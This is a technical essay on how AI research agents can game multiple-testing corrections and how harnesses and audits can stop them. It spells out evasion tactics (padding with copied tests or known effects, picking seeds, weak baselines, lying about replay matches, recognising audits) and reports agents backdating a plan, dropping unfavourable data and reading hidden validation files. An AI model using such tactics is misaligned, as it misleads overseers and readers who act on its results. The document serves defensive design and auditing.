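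Another choice is how to group the tests. In *Comparison of type I error for multiple test corrections*, Nicodemus, Liu and colleagues (2005) counted blocks of neighbouring genetic variants instead of using eigenvalues. With 20 highly correlated tests, two blocking rules gave counts of no more than nine and error rates of 8.4% and 8.9%. Nyholt's formula gave a count of about 18 and an error rate of 3.3%.

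Some studies count the components, or uncorrelated directions, needed to explain a set share of the variation. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* sets this share at 90%, while *Feasibility and application of polygenic score analysis* sets it at 99.5%.

An agent can defeat a 90% cutoff without seeing any p-values. Suppose it has ten independent outcomes and adds 90 copies of any one of them. The copied outcome accounts for 91% of the total variation, so M_eff is 1 and every outcome gets a threshold of 0.05. If all ten nulls are true, the chance of at least one false discovery is 40%. A 99.5% cutoff requires about 1,800 copies, which a fast agent can still run.

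Li and Ji's formula resists this attack, since the count stays at ten, but it has another weakness: the count can jump when an eigenvalue crosses a whole number. If the three correlations in the matrix above were 0.49 instead of 0.5, the largest eigenvalue would be 1.98 and M_eff would be 3 instead of 2. An agent could lower the count by adjusting a control variable until the eigenvalue just reaches 2.

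*Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability* (Hiltunen and Rho, 2026) estimates the correlation between tests from how tightly their statistics cluster, assuming that every pair of tests is equally correlated. Adding many copies of an unremarkable result violates that assumption and makes the statistics cluster, which raises the estimated correlation and loosens the significance threshold.

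### Westfall-Young

The Westfall-Young method avoids estimating a count. It measures directly how extreme the best result tends to be when the treatment does nothing. For a randomised trial:

1. Shuffle the treatment labels among the patients, keeping each patient's outcomes together.
2. Recompute every test statistic and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat many times, and include the original data as one of the arrangements.
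4. Find the value that 95% of the recorded maxima do not exceed, and reject every null whose original statistic is above it.
5. Remove the rejected hypotheses and repeat from step 4 until nothing more passes.

An exact copy of a test doesn't raise the threshold, because it always has the same statistic as the original and so can't change the largest value in any shuffle. A near-copy raises the threshold only if its statistic is sometimes the largest in a shuffle.

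The method controls the FWER if shuffling leaves the joint distribution of the data for the true nulls unchanged. If the largest original statistic among the true nulls is within the 95% limit for those nulls alone, it is also within the limit for any larger set of tests that includes them, so no step rejects a true null.

Hemerik illustrates the gain with data on five car models, testing whether fuel economy is related to any of ten other variables at a level of 0.10. The threshold for the absolute correlation is 0.931, and two variables pass, with correlations of 0.953 and 0.941. Bonferroni applied to separate permutation tests finds nothing. Five cars can be shuffled in only 120 ways, and the smallest of the ten p-values is 2/120, which becomes 1/6 after correction. On a larger dataset, Holm's method makes 53 discoveries and Westfall-Young makes 74.

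The table shows how small the lowest p-value in the ten-outcome trial must be to pass if no other outcome does, before and after an agent copies that outcome. For simplicity, it treats the ten original outcomes as independent.

| Rule | No copies | One exact copy | 90 exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.0050 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| BH | 0.0050 | 0.0091 | 0.0455 |
| BY | 0.0017 | 0.0030 | 0.0088 |
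| Nyholt | 0.0050 | 0.0046 | 0.0028 |
| Li and Ji | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Components explaining 90% | 0.0056 | 0.0056 | 0.0500 |
| Westfall-Young | 0.0051 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 |

Only Li and Ji's formula and Westfall-Young are unaffected by exact copies. However, a single near-copy with a correlation of 0.99 counts as a whole extra test under Li and Ji's formula and lowers its threshold to 0.0045. The same near-copy hardly changes the Westfall-Young threshold.

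Westfall-Young still needs a fixed list of tests. An agent that drops the outcomes with large p-values gets a looser threshold, as it would under Bonferroni. The agent can also hide a harm by adding unrelated tests. If the tests are independent, a p-value of 0.004 is significant among 12 tests (threshold 0.0043) but not among 13 (threshold 0.0039). A badly scaled statistic that is occasionally very large can raise the cutoff that every other statistic must exceed, so a harness should put the statistics on a common scale, for example by converting them to p-values.

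The harness should also fix the number of shuffles and the random seed. An agent that wants to hide an effect could use fewer than 20 arrangements of the data, because the method then can't reject anything at 0.05. Even with 1,000, a true adjusted p-value of 0.05 comes out between about 0.036 and 0.064 in most runs, so an agent that can choose the seed can rerun a borderline test until the p-value falls below 0.05.

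## Taking the inputs out of the agent's hands

Westfall-Young is not the only correction that needs a harness to fix its inputs. A harness can protect any of them if the agent has no other way to get from a hypothesis to a result. An enforced correction then has five steps:

1. The agent declares a hypothesis, its family, the test, the correction method and a share of the error budget. The proofs behind the corrections treat all of these as constants, so the agent must settle them before it can know the result.
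2. The harness locks the declaration and records the time. Without a lock, the agent could rewrite the plan to fit the result. Without an outside clock, it could backdate the plan.
3. The harness runs the test on data the agent has not seen. An agent that has already explored the data can write a plan around the answer, and the lock would only preserve that plan.
4. The harness records the p-value and the decision, whatever they are. A failed test has used up part of the budget, and deleting it would give that part back.
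5. The harness updates the budget before it accepts another declaration. Otherwise the agent could submit several tests at once and spend the same money on each.

Before the five steps begin, a person has to set the total budget and list the families, because an agent that can open a new family or a new budget can bypass all five.

### Locking the plan

*CONFIRM* (2026) describes such a lock for agents that analyse brain scans. The agent turns a research question into a machine-readable plan that names the outcome, the control variables, the family of tests and the multiplicity penalty. Before the agent reads any outcome data, the software locks the plan and computes its hash, a short string that changes if anyone edits the file. Deterministic code, not the language model, then produces every number.

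A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not when it was written, so the harness has to supply the timestamp. In the studies behind *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI agent registered one analysis a day after computing its result, in a document stating that the registration came first.

The analysis also must not be able to start without a lock. The formal run of *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out long experiments, would not start unless all 167 locked files matched their hashes. But the lock left out the preregistration documents, whose hashes the researchers recorded only afterwards. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a platform that can seal a plan before a run, but one of its reported cases, a schizophrenia analysis, had no sealed plan and was only audited afterwards.

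### Data that do not exist yet

Locking an analysis in advance protects best when the data don't exist yet. This is hard to ensure when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts, because an agent can try one prompt after another until the labels support its hypothesis. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests registering the prompt and the analysis, then running them on the first eligible model released afterwards.

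They tested this on two tasks where there was no real effect. One asked models to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. The other asked which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. Prompts and settings that had produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next in 74% of cases for the first task and 73% for the second. About a quarter still produced a false effect, presumably because successive models share some biases, so a new model is a weaker safeguard than new patients would be.

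### A program that charges for every test

Sargsyan's software, the source of the earlier classifier example, has a single function for testing a hypothesis. It calculates LORD's threshold from the stored history, obtains the p-value, makes the decision and updates the budget. The programming language's type checker rejects code that skips the update, so an agent can't quietly compare a p-value with 0.05 instead.

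The language model writes only the code for improving a classifier. A fixed script gives that code an exploration dataset, freezes the resulting classifier, and compares it with a baseline on separate validation data. The script always uses the same permutation test, so the model can't switch to one that is easier to pass.

Instructions alone would not keep the validation data hidden. In one experiment, Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the validation file was, said that only validation accuracy counted, and told it to load any test data it could find. All 99 working programs it wrote read the file. When an operating-system sandbox removed the file from the programs' environment, none could read it. The main program in the released version does not yet use this sandbox. It only avoids passing the file to the model's code.

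The computer-checked proof requires four conditions:

| Condition | How the software tries to meet it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| P-values of true nulls are valid | A fixed permutation test on validation data | Experiment: it rejected 4.9% of true nulls at 0.05 |
| Each threshold depends only on earlier results | The program computes it from the stored history | Type checker |
| P-values of true nulls are independent of earlier decisions | Separate validation data for each hypothesis | Design of the script; sandbox tested separately |
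| Thresholds stay within the budget | LORD's formula | Computer-checked proof |

The proof covers the ordinary FDR only for rules without refunds. A separate computer-checked theorem limits the marginal FDR for LORD. Sargsyan relies on Javanmard and Montanari's original proof for LORD's ordinary FDR.

In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them real effects, testing everything at 0.05 gave an FDR of 41% and found 64% of the real effects. The LORD program reduced the FDR to 1.1% but found only 29% of the real effects. Part of that loss is specific to LORD, since BH, run once at the end, would find about 40% with the same distribution of p-values. Bonferroni would find about 20%. The simulation generated valid, independent p-values directly, so it tested the program's accounting but not the script that is supposed to produce such p-values.

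### The cost in data

If an agent tests each of m hypotheses on separate validation data, each gets about 1/m of the pool. With five hypotheses, a real effect that averages four standard errors when tested on the whole pool would pass Bonferroni's threshold of 0.01 about 92% of the time. On a fifth of the pool, the same effect averages only 1.8 standard errors and passes 22% of the time.

When Sargsyan tested five hypotheses on a small wine dataset, none passed. On a larger dataset, with about 720 validation examples per hypothesis, the software found all three real improvements and rejected neither of the two true nulls.

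Splitting the data is wasteful if the agent names all its hypotheses in advance, because Bonferroni doesn't need independent tests. Splitting helps when one result shapes the next hypothesis. Even then, a short project can run every test on the same validation data if the harness returns only "pass" or "fail" and the agent learns nothing else about that data. The second hypothesis can then depend only on the first answer, so it has two possible versions. The third has four, the fourth eight and the fifth 16. Including the first, that makes 31 possible hypotheses, and a threshold of 0.05/31 = 0.0016 corrects for all of them. The effect in the example would pass about 80% of the time. However, the number of possible hypotheses roughly doubles with each further test, and the argument fails if the harness reveals the p-values.

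### What the agent still chooses

Under Sargsyan's software, the agent still decides which hypotheses to propose and when, so it can place a doubtful test right after a likely discovery.

The agent can also write a weak baseline, which Sargsyan lists among the problems the software doesn't cover. Any competent classifier will beat a bad enough baseline, so the agent can reliably produce rejections, and LORD adds to its error budget after each one. A harness should therefore set the baseline as well, or use an error budget that doesn't grow after rejections.

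### A budget share fixed at registration

*Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) takes the second route with Promote, a protocol for AI agents that invent trading rules and watch how the rules perform. Each rule the agent registers uses up a share, π, of a lifetime budget of 1. The harness stores a hash of each rule's code and settings.

From the next trading day, the harness tracks the evidence with an e-process, a running e-value that remains valid whenever the agent stops. It starts at 1. Each day the harness multiplies it by 1 + λY, where Y is the rule's return after trading costs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and λ is the size of the bet. Promote averages the results for five bet sizes fixed in advance. If the rule has no edge, Y averages zero or less, so the e-process isn't expected to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 1/u is at most u. The harness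 promotes the rule if its e-process reaches 1/(0.05π), where π is the rule's share of the budget. This threshold is 80 for a rule with a quarter of the budget and 480 for a rule with 1/24.

The agent may use anything it knows at registration to choose a rule's share of the budget. It can give a large share to a rule that has been winning for months, because a rule without an edge still has at most a 0.05π chance of reaching its boundary afterwards, even if it was lucky before. The shares add up to at most 1, so the chance of ever promoting a rule without an edge is at most 5%, even if the rules depend on one another. Later evidence must not affect the share. If the agent could raise a rule's share from 1/24 to 1/4 after the rule reached 80, the rule would pass only because the agent had moved the boundary.

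An agent that abandons a rule doesn't get that rule's share back, because the rule has already had a chance to be promoted by luck. Each restart or near-copy with slightly different settings uses up another share.

Benhamou and colleagues tested Promote on 3,000 simulated research programmes, in which every rule's daily score was a fair coin flip. The agent looked for rules with strong recent records and registered about ten per programme. They counted the programmes that promoted at least one rule:

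| Method | Programmes with a false promotion |
|---|---|
| Checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly against 0.05 | 93% |
| An e-process for each rule, with no shared budget | 18% |
| Promote | 1.8% |

The second method allows repeated looks at one rule but gives every new rule a fresh 5%. Promote's result depended little on how the agent divided the budget. Reserving 12 equal shares gave 1.2%, and always spending half of what was left gave 2.4%.

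The drawback is slow detection. In another simulation, with 24 rules and equal shares, Promote detected an effect worth about 14% a year before costs in 70% of runs, typically after more than nine years of trading. On real market data from 2015 to 2026, it promoted none of the 24 rules, and the highest e-process reached only 1.93. The guarantee also covers only rules that never had an edge after registration, so a rule that once had an edge and lost it can still be promoted.

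### Paying by e-value

Even when a harness restricts what an agent can do, the agent's reward still affects what it tries to do. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a drug trial that costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If companies then test 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless.

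Flexibility about the approval standard after the results are in can create the same incentive. In another of their calculations, a pair of trials costs $50 million and approval is worth $10 billion. On average, a company testing a placebo loses $44 million if both trials must succeed, but gains $444 million if one success is enough.

Bates and colleagues cap the reward at the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value that the company chooses beforehand. Under a true null, an e-value averages at most 1, so the company can't expect to earn back more than it paid. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) gives the expected net payoff as C(E[e] − 1), where C is the cost and E[e] is the expected e-value. Bates and colleagues also prove the converse, that any payment rule under which useless drugs never make an expected profit is the trial's cost multiplied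 by an e-value. If the full reward is $1 billion and the trial costs $10 million, a company that knows its drug works does best by choosing a test at the 1% level and receiving the full reward if the drug passes and nothing otherwise.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to agents that choose when to stop. If the reward comes at the end, it must be the cost times an e-process. If the agent receives instalments that nobody can take back, a simple rule is to pay fixed amounts when the e-process first reaches certain levels. The amounts, each divided by its level, must add up to no more than the cost. For a $10 million trial, paying $50 million at level 10 and another $100 million at level 20 would use the whole allowance, since 50/10 + 100/20 = 10.

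These results assume that the agent pays the cost, and that it either maximises expected profit or dislikes risk. Bates and colleagues also assume that the agent knows whether the effect is real. An AI agent doesn't automatically meet any of these assumptions. Its user pays for the computing, so a designer would have to subtract a charge from the agent's reward to make the agent bear the cost.

Suppose the agent earns one point per discovery at a threshold of 0.05 and loses 0.05 points per test. It then gains nothing on average from testing a hypothesis it knows is a true null. But if it believes 10% of its hypotheses are real and has an 80% chance of detecting each real one, it still expects to gain 0.075 points per test. If it is right about the 10%, about 36% of its discoveries will be false. The penalty deters the agent from testing known nulls, but not from testing hypotheses it sincerely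 believes have a small chance of being real, so it doesn't replace a correction.

Known effects are an even bigger problem because each sure rejection earns 0.95 points, so the designer would have to exclude known effects from the reward. A risk-seeking agent may also gamble on a rare large reward, and training that reinforces only the best of many attempts could plausibly produce such an agent.

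### Research costs and the size of the correction

The cost of research also affects how strict a correction should be. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, model a regulator who wants to encourage useful experiments without making useless ones profitable. If an experiment with m equally important hypotheses costs C, and each discovery is worth b to the researcher, the best level for each test is

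C/(b × m).

A researcher who knows that none of the treatments has an effect then expects to earn b × m × C/(bm) = C, which equals the cost. If the cost is the same however many hypotheses the experiment tests, the level shrinks in proportion to 1/m, as under Bonferroni. If the cost grows in proportion to m, the level stays the same and no correction is needed.

Drug trials fall in between. Viviano and colleagues use published figures in which 46% of a late-stage trial's cost is fixed. They calculate that a significance level of 5% for one test should become 3.2% for two and 2.6% for three, and never fall below 1.4%. The Bonferroni level would be 2.5% for two tests and 1.7% for three, and would keep falling towards zero as tests were added.

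The model assumes that the researcher specifies the experiment in advance and that the reward rises in proportion to the number of discoveries. It covers several treatments or groups of people, but not several outcomes of one treatment, and it leaves out p-hacking and selective reporting. If the researcher needs only one success to earn the reward, the model implies a limit on the chance of any false discovery when no treatment works.

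For an AI agent working on an existing dataset, nearly all the costs are fixed. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, each model cost less than two cents on average, which points towards Bonferroni. If an agent has to recruit new patients for each hypothesis, its costs rise with the number of hypotheses, which points more towards no correction. Even then, the case for no correction is based on the researcher's incentives and leaves out the risk to a reader who will act on any positive result.

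### What no correction can repair

Unlogged tests can defeat any correction applied to the same data, so testing on new data is a better defence against hidden tests than trying to count them. Suppose an agent privately tests 200 independent true nulls and registers the ten with the smallest p-values. A Bonferroni correction over those ten, at the 5% level, then has a 63% chance of producing at least one false discovery. If the harness tests the ten on new data instead, the chance falls back to about 5%, no matter how many private tests came first.

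Even an accurate budget doesn't protect against invalid p-values. Sargsyan's original script compared classifiers with a t-test that treated 30 overlapping parts of the data as independent. That kind of test rejected 37% of true nulls at 0.05. In the wine run, the t-test gave three of the five hypotheses p-values below 0.0001, small enough to pass LORD's thresholds. The valid permutation test gave those three p-values of 0.125, 0.25 and 1. A harness that reruns an invalid test will reproduce the wrong answer, so a statistician has to check the test.

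Reused data can also reach the agent through its training. Even if a sandbox hides a file, the model may have memorized a public dataset or be able to load it from a software library. Benhamou and colleagues give a similar warning about testing trading rules on past prices, since a pretrained model's training data may already cover what the market did. A harness can't remove what the model has memorized, so a confirmatory test needs data from after the model's training or data that were never public.

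Finally, separate agents can each follow the rules and still exceed the limit together, as can a single agent that gets a new budget for each project. Splitting one budget among the agents solves this for the FWER. *Finite-Sample FDR Control for Greedy Aggregation over Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for the FDR when several sites pool their discoveries. Its method keeps the pooled FDR within the target if the sites' shares total no more than that target and depend only on masked information.

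The harness should therefore attach the budget to the dataset or the research question, not to the agent. Viviano and colleagues' model suggests correcting across studies that share costs, and agents that analyse the same dataset share almost all of them. The agents must also share one record of which data any of them has seen. If one agent explores the validation data and tells another what it found, the second agent's tests on that data no longer count as tests on unseen data.

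## Auditing a finished analysis

Many agents run without a harness, and an auditor then receives only a report, a log and perhaps a plan. With the full list of tests, the auditor can recompute any correction in seconds. The audit has four steps:

1. Check that the agent declared the family, order, method and level before it read the first p-value.
2. Rebuild the full list of tests from the log.
3. Recompute the findings under the declared plan and under the alternatives.
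4. Look for signs that the results steered the agent's choices.

If no usable declaration exists, the auditor can also rerun the agent to measure how much its choice of analysis depended on the result.

### Checking the declaration

The auditor finds the first log entry in which the agent saw a p-value, an effect estimate or a plot of the two groups. The agent must have made all four choices before that entry.

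A timestamp alone is weak evidence that decision rules came before the tests, because an agent may be able to edit it. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), one series of tests started 18 seconds after the decision rules entered a version-controlled repository, and the run's log recorded the identifier of that version. This is stronger evidence, because anyone backdating the rules would also have had to fabricate hours of model output.

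The autonomous agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) keeps append-only records, in which it can add entries but not change old ones. They include its plans, a label on each claim showing whether it is exploratory, and a program that regenerates every reported number without calling an AI model. The agent's instructions forbid it to read the records of earlier runs, but no access control enforces this. An agent that has read earlier results can file a plan that is correctly dated but based on the p-values in those results.

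The auditor should therefore also ask about earlier runs. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering a study. Trying fifteen prompts is often legitimate development work, but the registered prompt may be the one that happened to produce the expected pattern.

### Rebuilding the list of tests

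The final report is a poor source for this list. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had a language model look for flaws such as selective reporting in the work of two automated research systems. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time when it saw only the final paper and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. Both systems sometimes used part of the data, or generated their own, without saying so in the paper. (Neither trained on the test data, contrary to Kasirzadeh's account mentioned earlier.)

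A favourable methodological review doesn't rule out gaming either. When Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs, 86% of the resulting analyses passed an AI review. Human experts judged a sample of 40 analyses, and 31 were approved by most of the experts who reviewed them.

The auditor should list every test that returned a p-value, including repeats and tests run by helper agents. The FDA guidance notes that even a single outcome creates a multiplicity problem if a company analyses it at several doses, at several times or in several subgroups. Each of those analyses needs its own line in the list.

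An AI auditor can do much of the reading, but ordinary code should check the numbers. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), fewer than 1% of analyses reached a conclusion about the hypothesis that contradicted the direction of their own estimate. The AI auditor missed some of these errors, and a simple comparison of signs corrected them.

Tidy records may also help. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) had AI auditors check 50 claims from each of three research agents. Accuracy was lower for two of them, one of which had left only an unstructured working directory. But the auditing agents also differed, so the format of the records may not fully explain the gap.

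### Recomputing the findings

This invented log adds one outcome, blood pressure, to the ten-outcome trial. The other outcomes are numbered from the smallest p-value to the largest.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Plan: one family of 11 outcomes, Holm's method, level 0.05. Listed order: blood pressure, outcome 7, outcome 1, then the rest |
| 09:10 | Blood pressure: p = 0.0004 |
| 09:11 to 09:20 | Outcomes 1 to 10: p = 0.008, 0.021, 0.034, 0.12, 0.19, 0.33, 0.47, 0.58, 0.76, 0.91 |
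| 09:30 | Outcome 1 again, controlling for age (p = 0.009) and for sex (p = 0.011) |
| 09:40 | Four known effects, such as height on weight: p below 0.000001 each |
| 09:50 | New plan: BH over all 17 tests, level 0.05 |
| 09:55 | Report: the treatment affects blood pressure, outcome 1 and outcome 2 |

The agent's arithmetic is correct. Outcome 2's p-value of 0.021 is the ninth-smallest of 17, and it is below 9 × 0.05/17 = 0.026. But the agent filed the new plan 40 minutes after it saw the first p-value, so the 09:00 plan applies.

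| Recalculation at 0.05 | Blood pressure | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's version: BH, 17 tests | passes | passes | passes |
| Declared plan: Holm, 11 tests | passes | fails | fails |
| Whole log: Bonferroni or Holm, 17 tests | passes | fails | fails |
| Fixed sequence in the listed order | passes | fails | fails |
| Bonferroni, copies and known effects removed | passes | fails | fails |
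| BH, copies and known effects removed | passes | passes | fails |

Only the blood pressure finding survives the audit. Its adjusted p-value is 0.0068 even in the strictest of these calculations, Bonferroni over the whole log.

Outcome 1 (p = 0.008) is a closer case. Under BH, the blood pressure discovery raises the next threshold to 2 × 0.05/11 = 0.0091, so outcome 1 passes without any padding. The agent could have kept this finding if it had declared BH at 09:00, but it declared Holm's method, under which outcome 1 fails because the threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005.

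Outcome 2 passes only because of the known effects. It fails if the auditor removes only those four tests, but still passes if the auditor removes only the copies.

The fixed-sequence procedure stops at outcome 7, whose p-value is 0.47. The auditor has to use the planned order, because the order in which the agent ran the tests would have produced four discoveries. Under a rule with refunds, such as LORD, removing an early rejection changes the later thresholds, so the auditor must recalculate all of them.

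The declared plan determines which findings are accepted, and the other rows show how much each finding depends on the correction rule. An auditor who picks a row after seeing the table is choosing a method by its results, just as the agent did.

Removing tests needs similar care, so someone who hasn't seen the p-values should decide which tests are copies or known effects. The removals should only take findings away, not add new ones that pass because the threshold is looser. Dropping six tests, for example, raises Bonferroni's threshold from 0.0029 to 0.0045. The exception is an audit for hidden harms, which checks whether extra tests lowered the threshold enough to make a real warning miss it.

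### Warning signs

None of these signs proves that an agent gamed the correction.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drops data after seeing a result | The equipment failed on those days | See whether it also dropped faulty days that favoured the treatment |
| Near-copies surround one promising outcome | They are robustness checks | See whether outcomes that failed got the same checks |
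| Known effects come just before a doubtful test | The agent was checking that the data had loaded properly | See whether its other analyses begin the same way |
| A family is just small enough for a result to pass | The agent followed a textbook grouping | Rerun it without an enforced correction |
| The agent edits the analysis while writing the report | It found a bug | Compare the p-values before and after the edit |
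| Many p-values fall just below 0.05 | There are too few to show a pattern | Run one fixed analysis on the same datasets and compare |

The first sign has occurred in practice. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports a number of sessions in which an agent for testing product changes recommended removing readings from unfavourable days.

Other signs are common enough that an auditor needs a baseline to interpret them. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran Luna on the minimum-wage study, Luna edited the final analysis script after starting the report in about 23.5% of the runs. The reported p-values also bunched just below 0.05, mostly because Luna had switched to a different specification. That pattern was visible across nearly 3,000 runs, but an auditor could not have seen it in a single report.

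### Replaying the agent

Recomputing the log can't account for tests that the agent would have run on different data. Gunsilius and colleagues get around this by rerunning the agent:

1. Save the program that computes the p-value for the agent's chosen analysis. Call the reported p-value u.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run that program on each.
3. Put the subsamples with p-values at or below u in a favourable group and the rest in an unfavourable group.
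4. Start a fresh copy of the agent on subsamples from each group, with the original prompt, and let it choose an analysis.
5. Record how often it chooses the original analysis. Call this share a₁ in the favourable group and a₀ in the unfavourable one.

The corrected p-value is

u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀).

If there is no effect, a share u of datasets would look at least as favourable as the real one. The numerator is the chance that a dataset looks that good and the agent picks this analysis, and the denominator is the overall chance that the agent picks it. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same.

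Luna's finding in the immigration task had a p-value of 0.0123. Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable replays (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). The corrected p-value is

0.0123 × 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) = 0.030.

This is 2.42 times the reported value, a ratio that Gunsilius and colleagues call the selection multiplier. The finding remains significant at the 0.05 level after allowing for the limited number of replays.

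In the minimum-wage study, Sonnet chose its original analysis in 90.2% of favourable replays and 90.4% of unfavourable ones, so that analysis's p-value of 0.041 needed no correction. A Bonferroni correction for the 30 or so results Sonnet had looked at would have raised it to 1.

### How well replay works

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the method on Luna. They counted a finding as significant only if the upper 95% confidence bound for its corrected p-value was below 0.05. The table shows how often each approach gave a significant result.

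| Data | Datasets | Luna's own p-value | After replay | Test specified in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% | about 5% expected |
| Three real studies, placebo treatment | 102 | 97.1% | 5.9% | about 5% expected |
| Simulated trial, employment raised by 6.2 points | 99 | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trial, employment raised by 9.6 points | 99 | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

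The correction removes nearly all the false findings, though these samples are too small to show that the error rate is exactly 5%. The 5.1% rate comes from five of 99 datasets, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%. Across the three real studies, the rate ranged from 0% to 8.8%.

The loss of power is large for the smaller effect. Part of the loss arises because in 12 of the 99 datasets Luna reported an outcome that the programme didn't affect. When it reported an outcome that the programme did affect, the corrected test detected the effect 56.3% of the time.

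In a separate check, the agents followed known rules, so Gunsilius and colleagues could calculate the exact p-value. Under one rule, Luna had to report a named regression if it was negative and significant, and otherwise switch to the most negative alternative. Replay raised the p-value from 0.026 to 0.366, close to the exact value of 0.350. When the rule was to report the named regression whatever its result, replay left the p-value at 0.026.

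### Replays needed and missing matches

The method needs many replays because an agent may rarely choose the same analysis twice. The 5.1% figure comes from 640 replays per dataset, and the other rows of the table used 240. The immigration finding took 1,000 replays and the minimum-wage finding 3,000. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid for their agents, 640 replays would cost about $1,075. Using a pilot batch to decide how to divide the replays between the two groups reduced the number needed by a factor of three to five in some experiments.

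Even 640 replays may not include one that chooses the original analysis. This happened in 19 of the 99 simulated trials without an effect. The formula then gives no result, and Gunsilius and colleagues treat the finding as non-significant. An auditor should report such a finding as unconfirmed, since the lack of a match doesn't show that it is false.

Auditors shouldn't wait too long to replay an analysis, because the replay needs the same model and settings as the original run. Luo and colleagues had to replace one system's coding model after the model's developer retired it.

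### What replay assumes

The proof requires the agent's selection to be stable across sample sizes. The simulated trial had 2,000 participants, but each replay used only 200. If a pattern in the full data influences the agent's choice but is too weak to notice among 200 people, the replays will underestimate the selection, no matter how many are run.

The chosen analysis must also recur across subsamples. This is more likely with a narrower prompt, because an agent told to "find something interesting" may pick something different on almost every subsample.

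The agent has to describe its analysis honestly. In each replay, the agent chooses an analysis, states its statistical model and null hypothesis, then sees the original description and judges whether the two match. For the minimum-wage study, Gunsilius and colleagues had Sol review the 3,000 matches instead of relying on Luna, and Sol could not resolve 15 of them.

They also assume that each analysis has one fixed way of computing its p-value. If an agent runs the same regression with three standard error formulas and reports the smallest p-value, the comparison would count all three as the same analysis and miss the selection, because it ignores standard errors.

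Finally, the method accounts only for selection by the agent. A user who rewrites the prompt until a result appears adds selection that the replays don't reproduce. The subsampling also requires independent units, such as people or whole countries, so it can't be used on ordinary time series.

Miao and colleagues' Agentic Bootstrap runs agents with different prompts on the same full dataset, rather than on subsamples. It then calculates an m-value, the probability that another analysis path would give a claim at least as extreme. A low m-value marks an unusual analysis, but a high one doesn't rule out selection. Luna's immigration finding had an m-value of 0.23, although replay had detected selection. The m-value also depends on which prompts the auditor includes.

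### Whether an agent could defeat a replay

To keep its p-value unchanged, an agent that recognises a replay must choose the original analysis equally often in both groups. Behaving well is not enough, and a fresh copy of the agent doesn't know which analysis the original run chose.

The agent could still evade the audit by using the textbook analysis in every replay. If it had originally reported an unusual analysis, the replays would never match and the finding would fail. But if it had reported the textbook analysis because that happened to look good, the replays would match equally often in both groups and hide the selection.

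Lying about matches is easier, because by then the agent has seen the original description. In the simulated trials without an effect, about 10.1% of favourable replays and 0.31% of unfavourable ones matched. At those rates, the correction raises a p-value of 0.01 to 0.25. If the agent falsely declares a match in 5% of the replays that don't match, the corrected value falls to 0.027. A separate model should therefore judge the matches.

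Gunsilius and colleagues also hid the replays from the agents. Each copy saw only its own folder, and the researchers updated the sample sizes in the codebook because agents in early trials had noticed that they didn't match the data and tried to explain why. Sampling without replacement avoided duplicate records, which could also have given the replay away. The logs from the immigration task contained no sign that the agents noticed the missing countries.

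Frontier models can often recognise a test when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A replay should be harder to spot, since it uses the same prompt and the same kind of data as the original run. A model that recognises a test also won't necessarily change its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which recognising a test and acting on it were separate abilities.

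The agents in these experiments received no reward for surviving a replay. An agent trained on such a reward might learn to choose textbook analyses for small datasets and search freely on large ones. That would violate the stability assumption even if the agent never recognised a replay.
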